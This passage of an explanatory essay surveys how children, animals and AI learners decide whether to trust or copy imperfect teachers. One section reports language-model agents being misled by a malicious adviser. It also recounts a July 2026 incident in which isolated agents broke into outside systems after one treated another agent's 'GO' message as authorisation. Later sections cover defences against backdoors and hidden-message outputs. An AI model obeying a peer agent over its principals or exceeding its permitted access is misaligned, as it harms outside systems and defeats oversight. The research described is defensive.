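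Status and confidence influence young children less than a speaker's past accuracy does. In an experiment by Jaswal and Neely that Corriveau recounts, three- and four-year-olds initially preferred an adult's word over a child's, but reversed that preference once the adult had been wrong and the child had not. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers followed the more confident of two speakers 59 percent of the time when they knew nothing else about them, but only about 40 percent of the time when that speaker had made mistakes.

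Children may not act on the word of the informant they say is right. In *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, 60 children heard about an unfamiliar marsupial from a zookeeper or a motherly figure. Researchers then invited them to touch the animal, which was a stuffed toy hidden in a crate. Younger children tended to say that the zookeeper was right, but they touched the animal more readily when the motherly figure had spoken well of it.

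Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found that the children preferred knowledgeable informants and informants with positive social characteristics. Both effects were medium to large.

### Birds that reject a competitor's choice

A learner that distrusts a teacher can also do the opposite of what the teacher does. *Conceptual preferences can be transmitted via selective social information use* (Forsman, Kivelä and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Finnish forests with great tits and pied flycatchers, two species that compete for nest sites. The researchers put a large or small symbol around the entrance of a nest-box where great tits were breeding, and a symbol of the other size on an empty box nearby, so that the tits appeared to have chosen a size. Each of 124 female flycatchers could then choose between two boxes, one with a large symbol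 and one with a small symbol, both of a different shape from those on the first pair of boxes.

The main analysis covered 103 flycatchers that chose after the tits had begun laying. Of these, 44 chose the same relative size as the tits and 59 chose the opposite. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six, so the totals alone are weak evidence of rejection. The choices also varied with the birds' traits, which is stronger evidence. Older females copied more than young ones, especially when the tits' nest held many visible eggs, a sign of success. Large females, as measured by leg length, almost always rejected the tits' apparent choice.

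Forsman and colleagues suggest that large flycatchers reject the tits' choice because they are closer to the tits in size and compete with them more. Small females also tended to copy tits that had few, mostly hidden eggs, although the researchers had expected flycatchers to reject unsuccessful tits.

The researchers argue that rejection is an overlooked social learning strategy because most studies treat copying as the only response. If a teacher seems to be doing badly, rejecting its choices makes a learner less likely to pick up a harmful habit. But their experiment could not test whether rejection helps, because the symbols did not affect nest-box quality.

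Rejection is also most useful when there are few options. With two options, a teacher that is wrong 80 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 80 percent of the time, because the learner can do the opposite. With five options, a teacher that is wrong 80 percent of the time performs at chance, so rejecting its choice gains nothing. Even if a file agent correctly rejects its teacher's deletion, it still has to choose between archiving the file, backing it up and leaving it alone.

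### Skilled teachers with different aims

The large flycatchers may have rejected the tits' choices because their interests conflicted, not because the tits had chosen badly. Children gradually learn to consider other people's intentions. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds prefer the word of a kind person to that of a mean one. Children did not understand until they were four that what a known liar told them was false. At about the same age, they began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive, and they kept getting better at this until about six.

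A teacher may also be harmful to copy because its goals differ from the learner's, even if it doesn't mean to deceive. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, studied this with 150 adults in an online game. Players collected coloured gems, and a reward function, the rule that sets what each outcome is worth to an agent, gave each colour a number of points. Participants first watched two computer-controlled players, only one of which shared their reward function. Both always took the best route to the gem they valued most, so they were equally skilled.

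Later, participants could see which way each player went but not where the gems were. Of 72 participants, 63 followed the player that shared their reward function. When participants didn't know the value of the new gems, 50 followed that player on one level and 55 on the next.

Another 78 participants chose between two new players, having seen only that each made the same choices as one of the original two. On the first attempt, 52 followed the player who resembled the original player who shared their reward function. On the second, only 41 did, about what chance would produce. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants had become curious about the other gem.

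The file agent shows why competence and shared aims need separate judgements: greater skill makes a teacher with the wrong aim more dangerous. Suppose that a teacher achieves its aim with probability m and otherwise leaves the file alone. If archiving an old log is worth 1 to the user and deleting it is worth −10, then copying the teacher is worth m per log if it aims to archive them, and −10m if it aims to delete them to free disk space. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the value of copying the archiving teacher from 0.5 to 0.9, but lowers the value of copying the deleting teacher from −5 to −9.

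A teacher's good record is weak evidence of a shared aim if a teacher with a different aim would have done the same on those tasks. Two teachers with different aims might both remove exact duplicates, for example, and then a thousand correct removals would not show which one the agent was watching.

### Language models with bad advisers

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can judge an adviser's intentions. They gave six language models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answers and sent the agents suggestions, with instructions to help in some runs and to mislead in others. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external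 adviser.

Without advice, the agents solved about 71 percent of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31 percent. Skill did not reliably protect the agents, since success without advice did not correlate significantly with success under a malicious adviser across models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate dropped by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks.

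The agents could tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's suggested actions −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Their failure therefore resembles that of the children who said the zookeeper was right but acted on what the motherly figure told them. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users may have made them too trusting. Vaid's agents, which copied their teammates' cheating, may have had a similar weakness.

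Robinson and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet broke into outside systems. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm. But when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline on a shared message board, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the code.

The researchers built a program, which they call a vigilance harness, to make agents use their own judgement of advice. It prompts the model separately for what action the adviser recommends, how valuable that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. The model gives the last two answers without seeing the adviser's message, so persuasive wording in the message cannot affect them.

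The harness then updates λ, its trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5. If v is the value the model gave the recommended action, the new trust is

λ(new) = λ + 0.5|v|(P − λ), where P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)].

P is the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that the adviser is helpful. When the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If τ = 0.7, the agent follows the first piece of advice over its own choice only if v is above 0.89. Helpful advice has an average v of 0.54, which would raise λ only to 0.57.

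The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning in the agent's instructions that advice might be manipulative. Their averages imply the following success rates:

| Protection | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness prevented most of the harm but also lost most of the benefit. Its success rate was roughly the same as the 71 percent an agent would have achieved by ignoring every adviser. Judged by success rate alone, the harness is better than no protection only if about a third or more of advisers are malicious. When following bad advice can wipe a computer, it is worth using at a much lower proportion. The averages are rough because there were only 24 tasks, and only four of them involved websites.

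### Several teachers, none known to be safe

An agent with several teachers can use their agreement as evidence, even if it cannot judge any of them separately. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for groups of models in which some are unsafe and nobody knows which. The method is aimed at harms that inspection cannot reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

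Let k be the number of models and s the number assumed to be safe. The algorithm picks one model at random and has it produce an output y. It then finds the probability that each model would produce y, and accepts y with probability

(mean of the s lowest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).

If it rejects y, it starts again with another random model. After R failed rounds, it abstains. Suppose that three agents have to deal with an old log, and that two of them are safe, so k = 3 and s = 2:

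| Output | Safe agent A | Safe agent B | Unsafe agent | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Archive | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 68% |
| Back up, then archive | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Leave alone | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 86% |

For deletion, the two lowest probabilities are both 0, so the algorithm never accepts it. For archiving, the two lowest are 0 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.125. The mean of all three is 0.183, so the algorithm accepts a proposal to archive with probability 0.125/0.183, or 0.68. A learner that followed a randomly chosen agent would delete the log 20 percent of the time. With consensus sampling it never deletes the log, but it abstains 35 percent of the time with one round and 4 percent with three.

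Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any round, the chance of drawing an output y is the mean of the probabilities that all k models give it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the mean of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the mean for the s safest models, whatever the other models do. Each round therefore adds at most the average risk of the s safest models, and R rounds add at most R times that.

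This holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to list the harmful outputs in advance. But it does not make the risk zero. If the safe agents delete wrongly with an average probability of 0.001, the risk over five rounds is at most 0.005 per task. That bound is above the file agent's limit of 0.004 for a loss of 100, and the risk accumulates over repeated tasks.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy test because both safe sources were the same image model, so they assigned identical probabilities. The unsafe source also gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them easy to spot.

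### When safe models disagree or share a flaw

The algorithm can answer only if the safe models might produce the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap, Δ, by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output and adding these up. In the log example, Δ is 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.90. If more than half the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R.

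With s = 2 and Δ = 0.2, this is 0.9^R, or 35 percent after ten rounds. Overlap is often high for short answers, such as whether to archive or delete a file, but it can be tiny for long ones, because two safe models will rarely write the same 200-line script. If Δ were 0.001 and the unsafe model never produced anything the safe ones would, the algorithm would need about 1,390 rounds to answer half the time. The risk limit would then be 1,390 times the safe models' average risk.

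The algorithm does not filter out a flaw that all the models share. If three file agents learned from the same teacher and each deletes old logs 20 percent of the time, the algorithm accepts every deletion that one of them proposes. Like conformist copying, it removes rare faults but keeps common ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to work better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in one model, than against jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training and often work on many models.

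The method can also reject the best answer. If only one agent thinks to check where a folder's pointers lead, its plan might have probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0. This is the same pattern as the deletion above, so the algorithm would never accept the plan. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable because a model that stands out for its brilliance could also be the malicious one.

### A version that never abstains

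*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. If all R rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected outputs and shortlists up to s that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave each shortlisted output and returns the one with the largest total.

This can bring back the output that the original method was designed to exclude. Suppose the algorithm runs two rounds in the log example, drawing and rejecting archiving in one and deletion in the other. With s = 2, it shortlists both. With k − s = 1, it compares only the highest probability for each, which is 0.30 for archiving and 0.60 for deletion, so it deletes the log. Over all possible draws, the variant deletes the log 10 percent of the time, while the original abstains 12 percent of the time and never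 deletes it.

To account for this danger, the paper's risk limit adds a term equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback then returns something unsafe. This term becomes small after many rounds if the safe models overlap enough.

In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the variant returned a safe model's response 83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the original. But the original abstained 72 percent of the time, so it returned an unsafe model's response in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for the variant. When the unsafe models worked together, those unsafe-response rates rose to about 16 percent for the original and 32 percent for the variant.

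Which version is better depends on the loss from a bad answer. Suppose a safe model's response is worth 1, an unsafe model's is worth −L, and abstaining is worth 0. With a minority of unsafe models, the variant averages 0.66 and the original 0.13 at L = 1. At L = 10, the variant averages −0.88 and the original −0.58, so always abstaining would be better than using either.

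## Copying what the teacher was trying to do

A learner that works out what its teacher was trying to achieve can pursue the same aim without repeating the teacher's mistakes. Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner copies the teacher's actions, from emulation, in which it learns what result the actions produced and pursues that result in its own way. Suppose a teacher opens an unrelated settings window while moving old logs to an archive. An imitator opens the window too, while an emulator only gets the logs into the archive.

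### Opaque and transparent boxes

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, gave a puzzle box with food inside to 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda. A human demonstrator poked a tool into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out the food. The first step was useless, because a barrier under the top hole kept the tool away from the food. Half of the chimpanzees started with an opaque box, and half with a transparent one that let them see the barrier.

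The researchers repeated the experiment with 16 children aged 41 to 59 months at nurseries in Scotland. They told the children to get a sticker out of the box however they liked, and then left the room. The table shows the median share of tool insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
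| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied both steps, then mostly dropped the useless one once they could see that it did nothing, while the children kept copying it.

Chimpanzees that started with the transparent box mostly kept skipping the top hole when they moved to the opaque one. This was right, because the two boxes worked the same way. If the top hole had mattered in the opaque box, they would have left out an essential step. A file agent could make this mistake after practising in a test folder without pointers, where checking for them never changes anything.

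### Children who copy despite a warning

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this habit of copying needless steps and tried hard to stop it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps. For instance, an adult would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, then praise the children for saying that the feather was unnecessary. The same adult then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent objects, again adding needless steps.

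The children's odds of performing those steps were between 5 and 147 times as high, depending on the object, as those of 62 others who opened the objects without seeing a demonstration. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

The researchers then told the children that the study was over, and a hurried adult asked them to check whether a toy was back inside each object. Copying fell for one of the three objects but remained common. The researchers explicitly warned another 29 children that the adult might do something silly and told them not to copy it. These children copied about as often as those who received no warning.

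But they didn't copy every detail. When the adult needlessly turned a cage by an awkward handle, 78 percent of the children who copied the turn found an easier way to do it. They reproduced each change the adult made to the object, but chose their own movements.

### Infants who tell aims from accidents

Even infants sometimes copy selectively. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. If her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later used their own heads, but only 21 percent did if she was holding a blanket around herself. The rest of that group pressed the lamp by hand. The researchers' explanation, called rational imitation, is that infants copy an odd method when the adult could have chosen an easier one, since she must then have had a reason.

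Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011. Infants have to lean on their hands to bend that far forward, and only the adult with free hands had rested hers on the table. The infants may have copied the version they could physically perform.

Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 experiments tested whether children can identify an aim that the teacher never achieves. Children aged 18 months who watched an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail as his hands slipped off pulled such toys apart about as often as children who had seen him succeed. Children rarely did so after watching a machine make the same slipping movements. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* notes a dispute about whether this task measures an understanding of intentions or only of desires, but a learner can correct a failed attempt with either kind of understanding.

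Accidents are easier to recognise when the teacher reacts to them. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a task in which an adult flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" Malinda Carpenter and colleagues found in 1998 that infants aged 14 to 18 months copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones.

Chimpanzees can also learn from someone else's failure. Horner and Whiten describe an experiment by Call, Carpenter and Tomasello in which chimpanzees watched someone try one way of opening a tube and fail, then used the other way themselves. According to *Copying results and copying actions* (2005), the chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while children often reproduced actions.

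### Rival explanations of overimitation

Lyons and colleagues argue that children overimitate because they misread cause and effect. When children see an adult do something on purpose to an unfamiliar object, they automatically treat the action as part of how the object works. To test this, the researchers had an adult perform a needless step on one half of an object and the useful step on the other. Children copied the needless step much more often when a connector joined the halves. Without the connector, the step could have worked only at a distance, and children performed it no more often than they would naturally. If children simply wanted to copy the adult, they should have behaved the same way in both cases.

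*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites another result that fits this explanation. Children copied a needless step less often when the adult used a different tool for it, which may have made the step easier to judge separately.

Causal misreading explains other evidence less well. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used objects that children already understood, yet 62 percent of the children copied at least one needless step. Older children copied more, and children who copied a step later rated it sillier than children who hadn't copied it did. Adults also copy needless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

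A second explanation is that children see the needless step as a social norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that a child who thinks this should expect everyone to follow the norm and see skipping the step as a mistake. Ben Kenward found in 2012 that preschoolers did object when a puppet skipped a needless step.

A third explanation is affiliation: children copy to share an experience with the adult or to be liked. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* partially supports this. Children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, but preferred to copy the kind ones once they knew the task had several solutions. Affiliation cannot explain all copying, because people also copy when there is nobody to please. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of overimitation among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment.

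These causes may well operate together. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* warns that experiments differ so much in their tasks and scoring that their results are hard to combine. The cause matters for getting a learner to stop copying. Evidence that a step does nothing should help a learner that has misread the object, but a learner that sees the step as a rule may already know this, so the evidence may not stop it from copying.

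### When an unexplained step is worth copying

Copying a step without understanding it can be sensible if the learner cannot tell whether the step prevents harm. Let e be the effort the step takes, w the chance that it prevents a loss L, and z the chance that it causes such a loss. The learner should copy the step if

(w − z)L > e.

Suppose the file agent's teacher always runs an unexplained command before clearing a folder. If the command takes 0.05 in effort and cannot do damage, z is 0. With L = 100, the command is worth copying if it prevents a loss more than once in 2,000 tasks. It might list the folder's pointers, which would have been well worth the effort in the September accident.

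The same reasoning can justify leaving a step out. If the unexplained command deletes something, z may be larger than w, and the agent should not run it until it knows why the teacher does. Copying everything, as children do, is therefore fairly safe for taps and checks but dangerous for actions that cannot be undone.

*Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a theory called "copy-all, refine later", in which learners first copy everything and then drop what experience shows to be unnecessary. But experience is a poor guide to rare dangers, so a learner should drop a step that might be a safety check only after finding out what it does, as the chimpanzees did when they saw the barrier.

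### Deciding how long to watch

Working out a teacher's aim takes time, and the answer may be useless to the learner. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off with an online treasure hunt. Each player had to reach a particular chest, and barriers blocked some chests. To pass a barrier, the player needed an amulet that only one of several wizards held. A computer-controlled expert knew which wizard had it, but might be heading for a different chest. At each turn, players could either move or watch the expert take one step, which carried a smaller penalty than moving.

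The researchers' model of a player assumes that the expert plans well. It uses Bayes' rule to infer from the expert's steps which chest the expert wants and which wizard it believes has the amulet. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, write the expected cost of watching as

Q = Σ p_i(cT_i + C_i).

Here p_i is the probability of hypothesis i about the expert's goal and beliefs, and c is the cost of watching one step. T_i is the number of steps until watching either identifies the right wizard or rules out the hypothesis, and C_i is the cost of finishing the task afterwards. The player keeps watching while Q is less than the cost of acting now.

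Suppose the player would lose 40 points by acting now and 1 point for each step spent watching. If the expert needs the same amulet, four steps of watching will reveal the wizard and reduce the remaining loss to 25, for a total of 29. If the expert is going elsewhere, the player will watch for three steps before finding that out and still lose another 40, for a total of 43. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, Q is 36, so the player should watch. If the expert's first steps reduce the chance of a shared need to 20 percent, Q rises to 40.2 and the player should stop watching.

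People behaved much like the model. In the 2025 experiment, which recruited 222 people, players took an average of 37.9 steps per game and the model took 37.2. A simulated player that always watched until the expert reached a wizard or finished took 46.4.

The 2026 paper reports four more experiments with 321 participants. The model's predictions of how long people watched scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Versions that lacked the inference about goals, the comparison of costs, or both scored no more than 0.21. People watched somewhat longer than the model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

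One experiment included a novice who did not know where the amulet was. On a map where the novice was about to try one of only a few wizards, people watched it more than the expert, because its next steps would reveal a lot. They watched the expert when there were many wizards. People were judging how much they could learn from each agent's behaviour, which depended only partly on expertise.

These players used the expert's knowledge without adopting the expert's aim, which is what a learner with a partly unsafe teacher needs to do. A file agent could watch a teacher delete duplicates, learn to recognise them, and archive them instead. The game made this easier than usual because players knew their own goals and who the experts were.

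### Correcting a clumsy teacher

Most machine learners cannot ask what a demonstration was meant to show. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that the teacher meant to do something close to what the recordings contain. For each recorded action a in situation s, their method considers a set C(s, a) of actions within a distance Δ of it. Training minimises

−Σ Σ π̂(a′|s) log π(a′|s),

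where the first sum runs over the recordings and the second over the actions a′ in each set. π is the policy, and π̂ is the same policy with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 within the set.

If the policy gives the whole set a probability of m, each recording contributes H(π̂) − log m to this total, where the entropy H measures how widely the policy spreads its choices within the set. Training therefore pushes the policy to put all its probability on one action in the set, even if nobody demonstrated that action. A policy that puts 90 percent of its probability in the set, split evenly between two actions, contributes 0.80, while one that always takes a single action in the set contributes 0.

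Neural networks also tend to output similar actions in similar situations, so with this freedom they learn a simpler policy that smooths out the teacher's errors. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

Twenty people each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes, and they sometimes missed the puck. Robots trained on samples of this recorded play hit the puck more often with the new method than with ordinary cloning or two other methods for learning from imperfect teachers. In simulations, the method improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 39 percent at balancing a pole and 21 percent at moving a can. But if Δ was much larger than the teacher's errors, the method could do worse than ordinary cloning.

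The method needs a measure of distance that reflects what actions do. Two nearby joystick positions move a robot in much the same way, but "archive" and "delete" can be neighbours in a menu and have very different results. If Δ were large enough to include both, a policy that always deleted and one that always archived would both have a loss of 0, and the recordings would no longer determine which one the agent learned.

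### Inferring danger from care

A teacher's caution can reveal a danger that never appears in the recordings. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, built this idea into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a teacher's behaviour. Ordinary versions of the method have trouble telling a catastrophe from a minor nuisance, because a good teacher avoids both.

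They used a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent moving at care level c goes in its chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each level of care has the same additional cost. If Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, their basic method looks for the rewards R that maximise

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a)] − λ‖R‖₁,

where π(s) is the teacher's choice and the maximum covers all the other actions. The first part favours rewards that make the teacher's choices clearly the best. The second favours explanations in which few things matter, although the researchers set λ to 0 in their test.

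A simplified calculation shows how a learner can infer the loss a teacher expects from a slip by observing how much care the teacher takes, without seeing an accident. Suppose each level of care reduces the teacher's reward by k, and a slip causes an expected loss of D. Going from level c − 1 to level c lowers the chance of a slip by 2^(−c), so it is worthwhile only if 2^(−c)D is at least k. A sensible teacher that stops at level c must believe that D is between 2^c k and 2^(c+1)k. If k is 0.1, a teacher that stops at level 3 expects a slip to cause a loss of between 0.8 and 1.6, while one that stops at level 10 expects a loss of between about 102 and 205.

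In the grid, a method that ignored care greatly underestimated the penalty for falling, even after 10,000 demonstrations. A method that used information about care recovered the penalty's severity from 100 computer-generated demonstrations. A variant for imperfect players also identified the severe penalty from ten games played by one of the researchers, although its estimates varied considerably. Players set their level of care by holding down a key, so the experiment did not test whether a learner can recognise care from ordinary behaviour, such as slowing down.

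A partly unsafe teacher may be careless exactly when the situation is dangerous. If it clears folders at level 0, the calculation implies that D is less than 2k, and the learner concludes that clearing folders is nearly harmless. The learner reaches the same false conclusion if the teacher isn't harmed by the loss of someone else's files.

### Students that overrule their teachers

A teacher may also make mistakes because it knows less than the student. In 2023 OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns studied weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels examples and a stronger one learns from the labels. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

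(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap. On predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, it closed only about a tenth.

To let the student overrule bad labels, the researchers changed the objective to

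(1 − α)CE(f, f_weak) + αCE(f, f_hard).

CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's predictions f match the target. The first target, f_weak, is the teacher's label. The second, f_hard, is the student's own prediction rounded to a definite answer. A larger α gives more weight to the student's prediction. With this objective, GPT-4 closed nearly 80 percent of the gap on the language tasks.

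Suppose a weak teacher assigns a 30 percent chance that a command is unsafe and the student assigns 90 percent. With α = 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training changes the student's estimate only slightly. With α = 0, training would lower the estimate to 0.3. But the objective also preserves confident mistakes. If the student wrongly classifies a command as safe and the teacher assigns an 80 percent chance that it is unsafe, the target for "unsafe" is only 0.2.

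In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues helped explain when students improve on their teachers. They proved that, under certain conditions, the student's average squared error is at most the teacher's error minus the average squared disagreement between them. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. If the student reproduces every label, the disagreement is zero and its error equals the teacher's. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student can represent the correct answers.

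The same year, Wenkai Yang and colleagues also found that when training combined conflicting aims, such as being helpful and being harmless, strong students could behave well on cases within the weak teacher's knowledge but badly on cases outside it. The problem tended to grow with the gap in ability. Letting a student overrule its teacher therefore makes the student safer only if its judgement is better than the teacher's on the points that matter.

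### Slips and intended harm

Methods that remove a teacher's slips can make its intended harm worse. Sagheb and Losey compared their method with an earlier one, BCND, which weights each recorded action by its probability under the previous version of the policy. Common actions gain weight in each round and rare ones lose it.

If a teacher archives 80 percent of old logs and deletes the rest by mistake, an ordinary clone starts with the same proportions. After one round of this weighting, it would archive 94 percent of the logs, and after two rounds 98.5 percent. But if the teacher wants to free disk space, and so deletes 80 percent of the logs and archives the rest only by mistake, the same two rounds would produce an agent that deletes 98.5 percent. This agent would have inferred the teacher's aim correctly, but it would be more dangerous than the teacher. With archiving worth 1 and deletion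 worth −10, the average result would fall from −7.8 to −9.8 per log.

Even a mostly well-meaning teacher may have a few harmful aims. Suppose 5 percent of its acts are unsafe, and four-fifths of those are slips. A learner that removed every slip would still act unsafely 1 percent of the time. That is below the 3.6 percent limit for copying when L = 10, but above the 0.4 percent limit when L = 100.

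The learner often can't tell from behaviour alone whether an act was a slip, because a teacher that deletes a file by mistake and doesn't notice will carry on as if it had meant to. In those cases, someone else has to tell the learner which demonstrations were harmful.

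## Learning from demonstrations marked as bad

Seeing a mistake can help a learner that knows it was a mistake. In 2001 the psychologists Stephen Want and Paul Harris showed children a toy in a transparent tube with a trap in it. Pushing the toy from one end got it out, but pushing from the other end dropped it into the trap. Some children only saw an adult get the toy out, while others first saw the adult drop it into the trap and then get it out. Three-year-olds did better if they had seen the mistake too, but two-year-olds did not.

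Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten found no such benefit in 2007, when they gave chimpanzees and children a similar task. Those who saw both errors and successes mastered it no faster than those who saw only successes. A mistake is useful only if the learner can tell which part of the performance caused it, and doing so may have been too hard in this task.

AI developers face the same difficulty when they know only that a recording went wrong somewhere. Suppose the file agent has 1,000 recorded sessions of its teacher, 300 of which include a harmful deletion, and users' complaints have identified 50 of those 300. Discarding the 50 lowers the share of harmful sessions only from 30 percent to 26 percent. To do much better, the agent must use the 50 marked sessions to recognise the other 250.

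### Finding the dangerous step

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) is an algorithm for a learner that has a few recordings marked as undesirable, many unmarked ones and no chance to practise. The recordings contain no rewards, and nobody has marked individual actions. SafeMIL learns a cost function ĉ(s, a), which estimates how risky action a is in situation s on a scale from 0 to 1.

The algorithm repeatedly draws K recordings from the marked set and another K from the unmarked set, and gives each group the score

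S = (1/K) Σ Σ γᵗ ĉ(s, a).

The sums run over the recordings in the group and the steps t in each recording, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. The score is therefore the average total cost of a recording. Training minimises

−log [exp(S_marked) / (exp(S_marked) + exp(S_unmarked))],

which falls as the marked group's score rises above the other group's.

Comparing groups works better than comparing single recordings, because an unmarked recording may be as bad as a marked one. If a fraction α of the unmarked recordings is safe, a group of K unmarked recordings contains at least one safe recording with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.1, this probability is 10 percent for a single recording, 57 percent for a group of eight and over 99.99 percent for a group of 128, the size that Burnwal and colleagues used in their main tests.

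The algorithm can identify risky actions because they are more common in the marked recordings. Routine backups appear about equally often in both sets, so raising their penalty raises both scores and barely changes the loss. Clearing a folder without checking its pointers is more common in the marked set, so raising its penalty widens the gap between the scores. But the algorithm can also penalize the wrong action. If the teacher lists a folder's contents only before clear-outs, and most marked sessions include a clear-out, listing will be more common in the marked set too, and the algorithm may penalize a useful check.

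Finally, SafeMIL trains a clone on the unmarked recordings, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is its estimated total cost and β is 0.5. A session with C = 0.2 has a weight of 0.67, while one with C = 3 has a weight of 0.0025. If a fifth of the teacher's sessions with old logs end in deletion and have the lower weight, and the rest have the higher weight, the clone deletes old logs about 0.1 percent of the time.

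### Reward and cost on six tasks

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks. In three of them, a walking, swimming or four-legged robot had to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a robot had to circle an area, reach a series of goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each task came with 200 unmarked recordings and 50 marked ones, which showed robots that earned high rewards but broke the safety rules.

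The researchers compared SafeMIL with plain cloning of the unmarked recordings and with three methods that also used the marked ones. SafeDICE estimates how often safe behaviour would lead to each situation and action. DWBC trains a classifier to separate marked from unmarked behaviour, and T-REX learns a reward function that ranks unmarked recordings above marked ones. Each method then uses its estimates to weight the cloning.

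In the table, a return of 0 matches random behaviour, and a return of 1 matches a reference policy that learned from the true rewards and costs. A cost of 0 also matches the reference policy, and lower costs are safer. The middle column shows whichever of the three other methods had the lowest cost.

| Task | Plain cloning (return / cost) | Safest other method (return / cost) | SafeMIL (return / cost) |
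|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.97 / 14.7 | 0.97 / 6.9 | 0.99 / 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 0.87 / 89.8 | 0.80 / 60.4 | 0.87 / 10.2 |
| Ant | 1.00 / 38.5 | 0.99 / 25.7 | 0.95 / 0.9 |
| Circle | 1.08 / 83.4 | 0.88 / 4.8 | 0.94 / 39.2 |
| Goal | 1.70 / 10.3 | 1.59 / 11.0 | 1.46 / 5.6 |
| Button | 1.02 / −10.7 | 1.14 / −15.4 | 0.95 / −10.3 |

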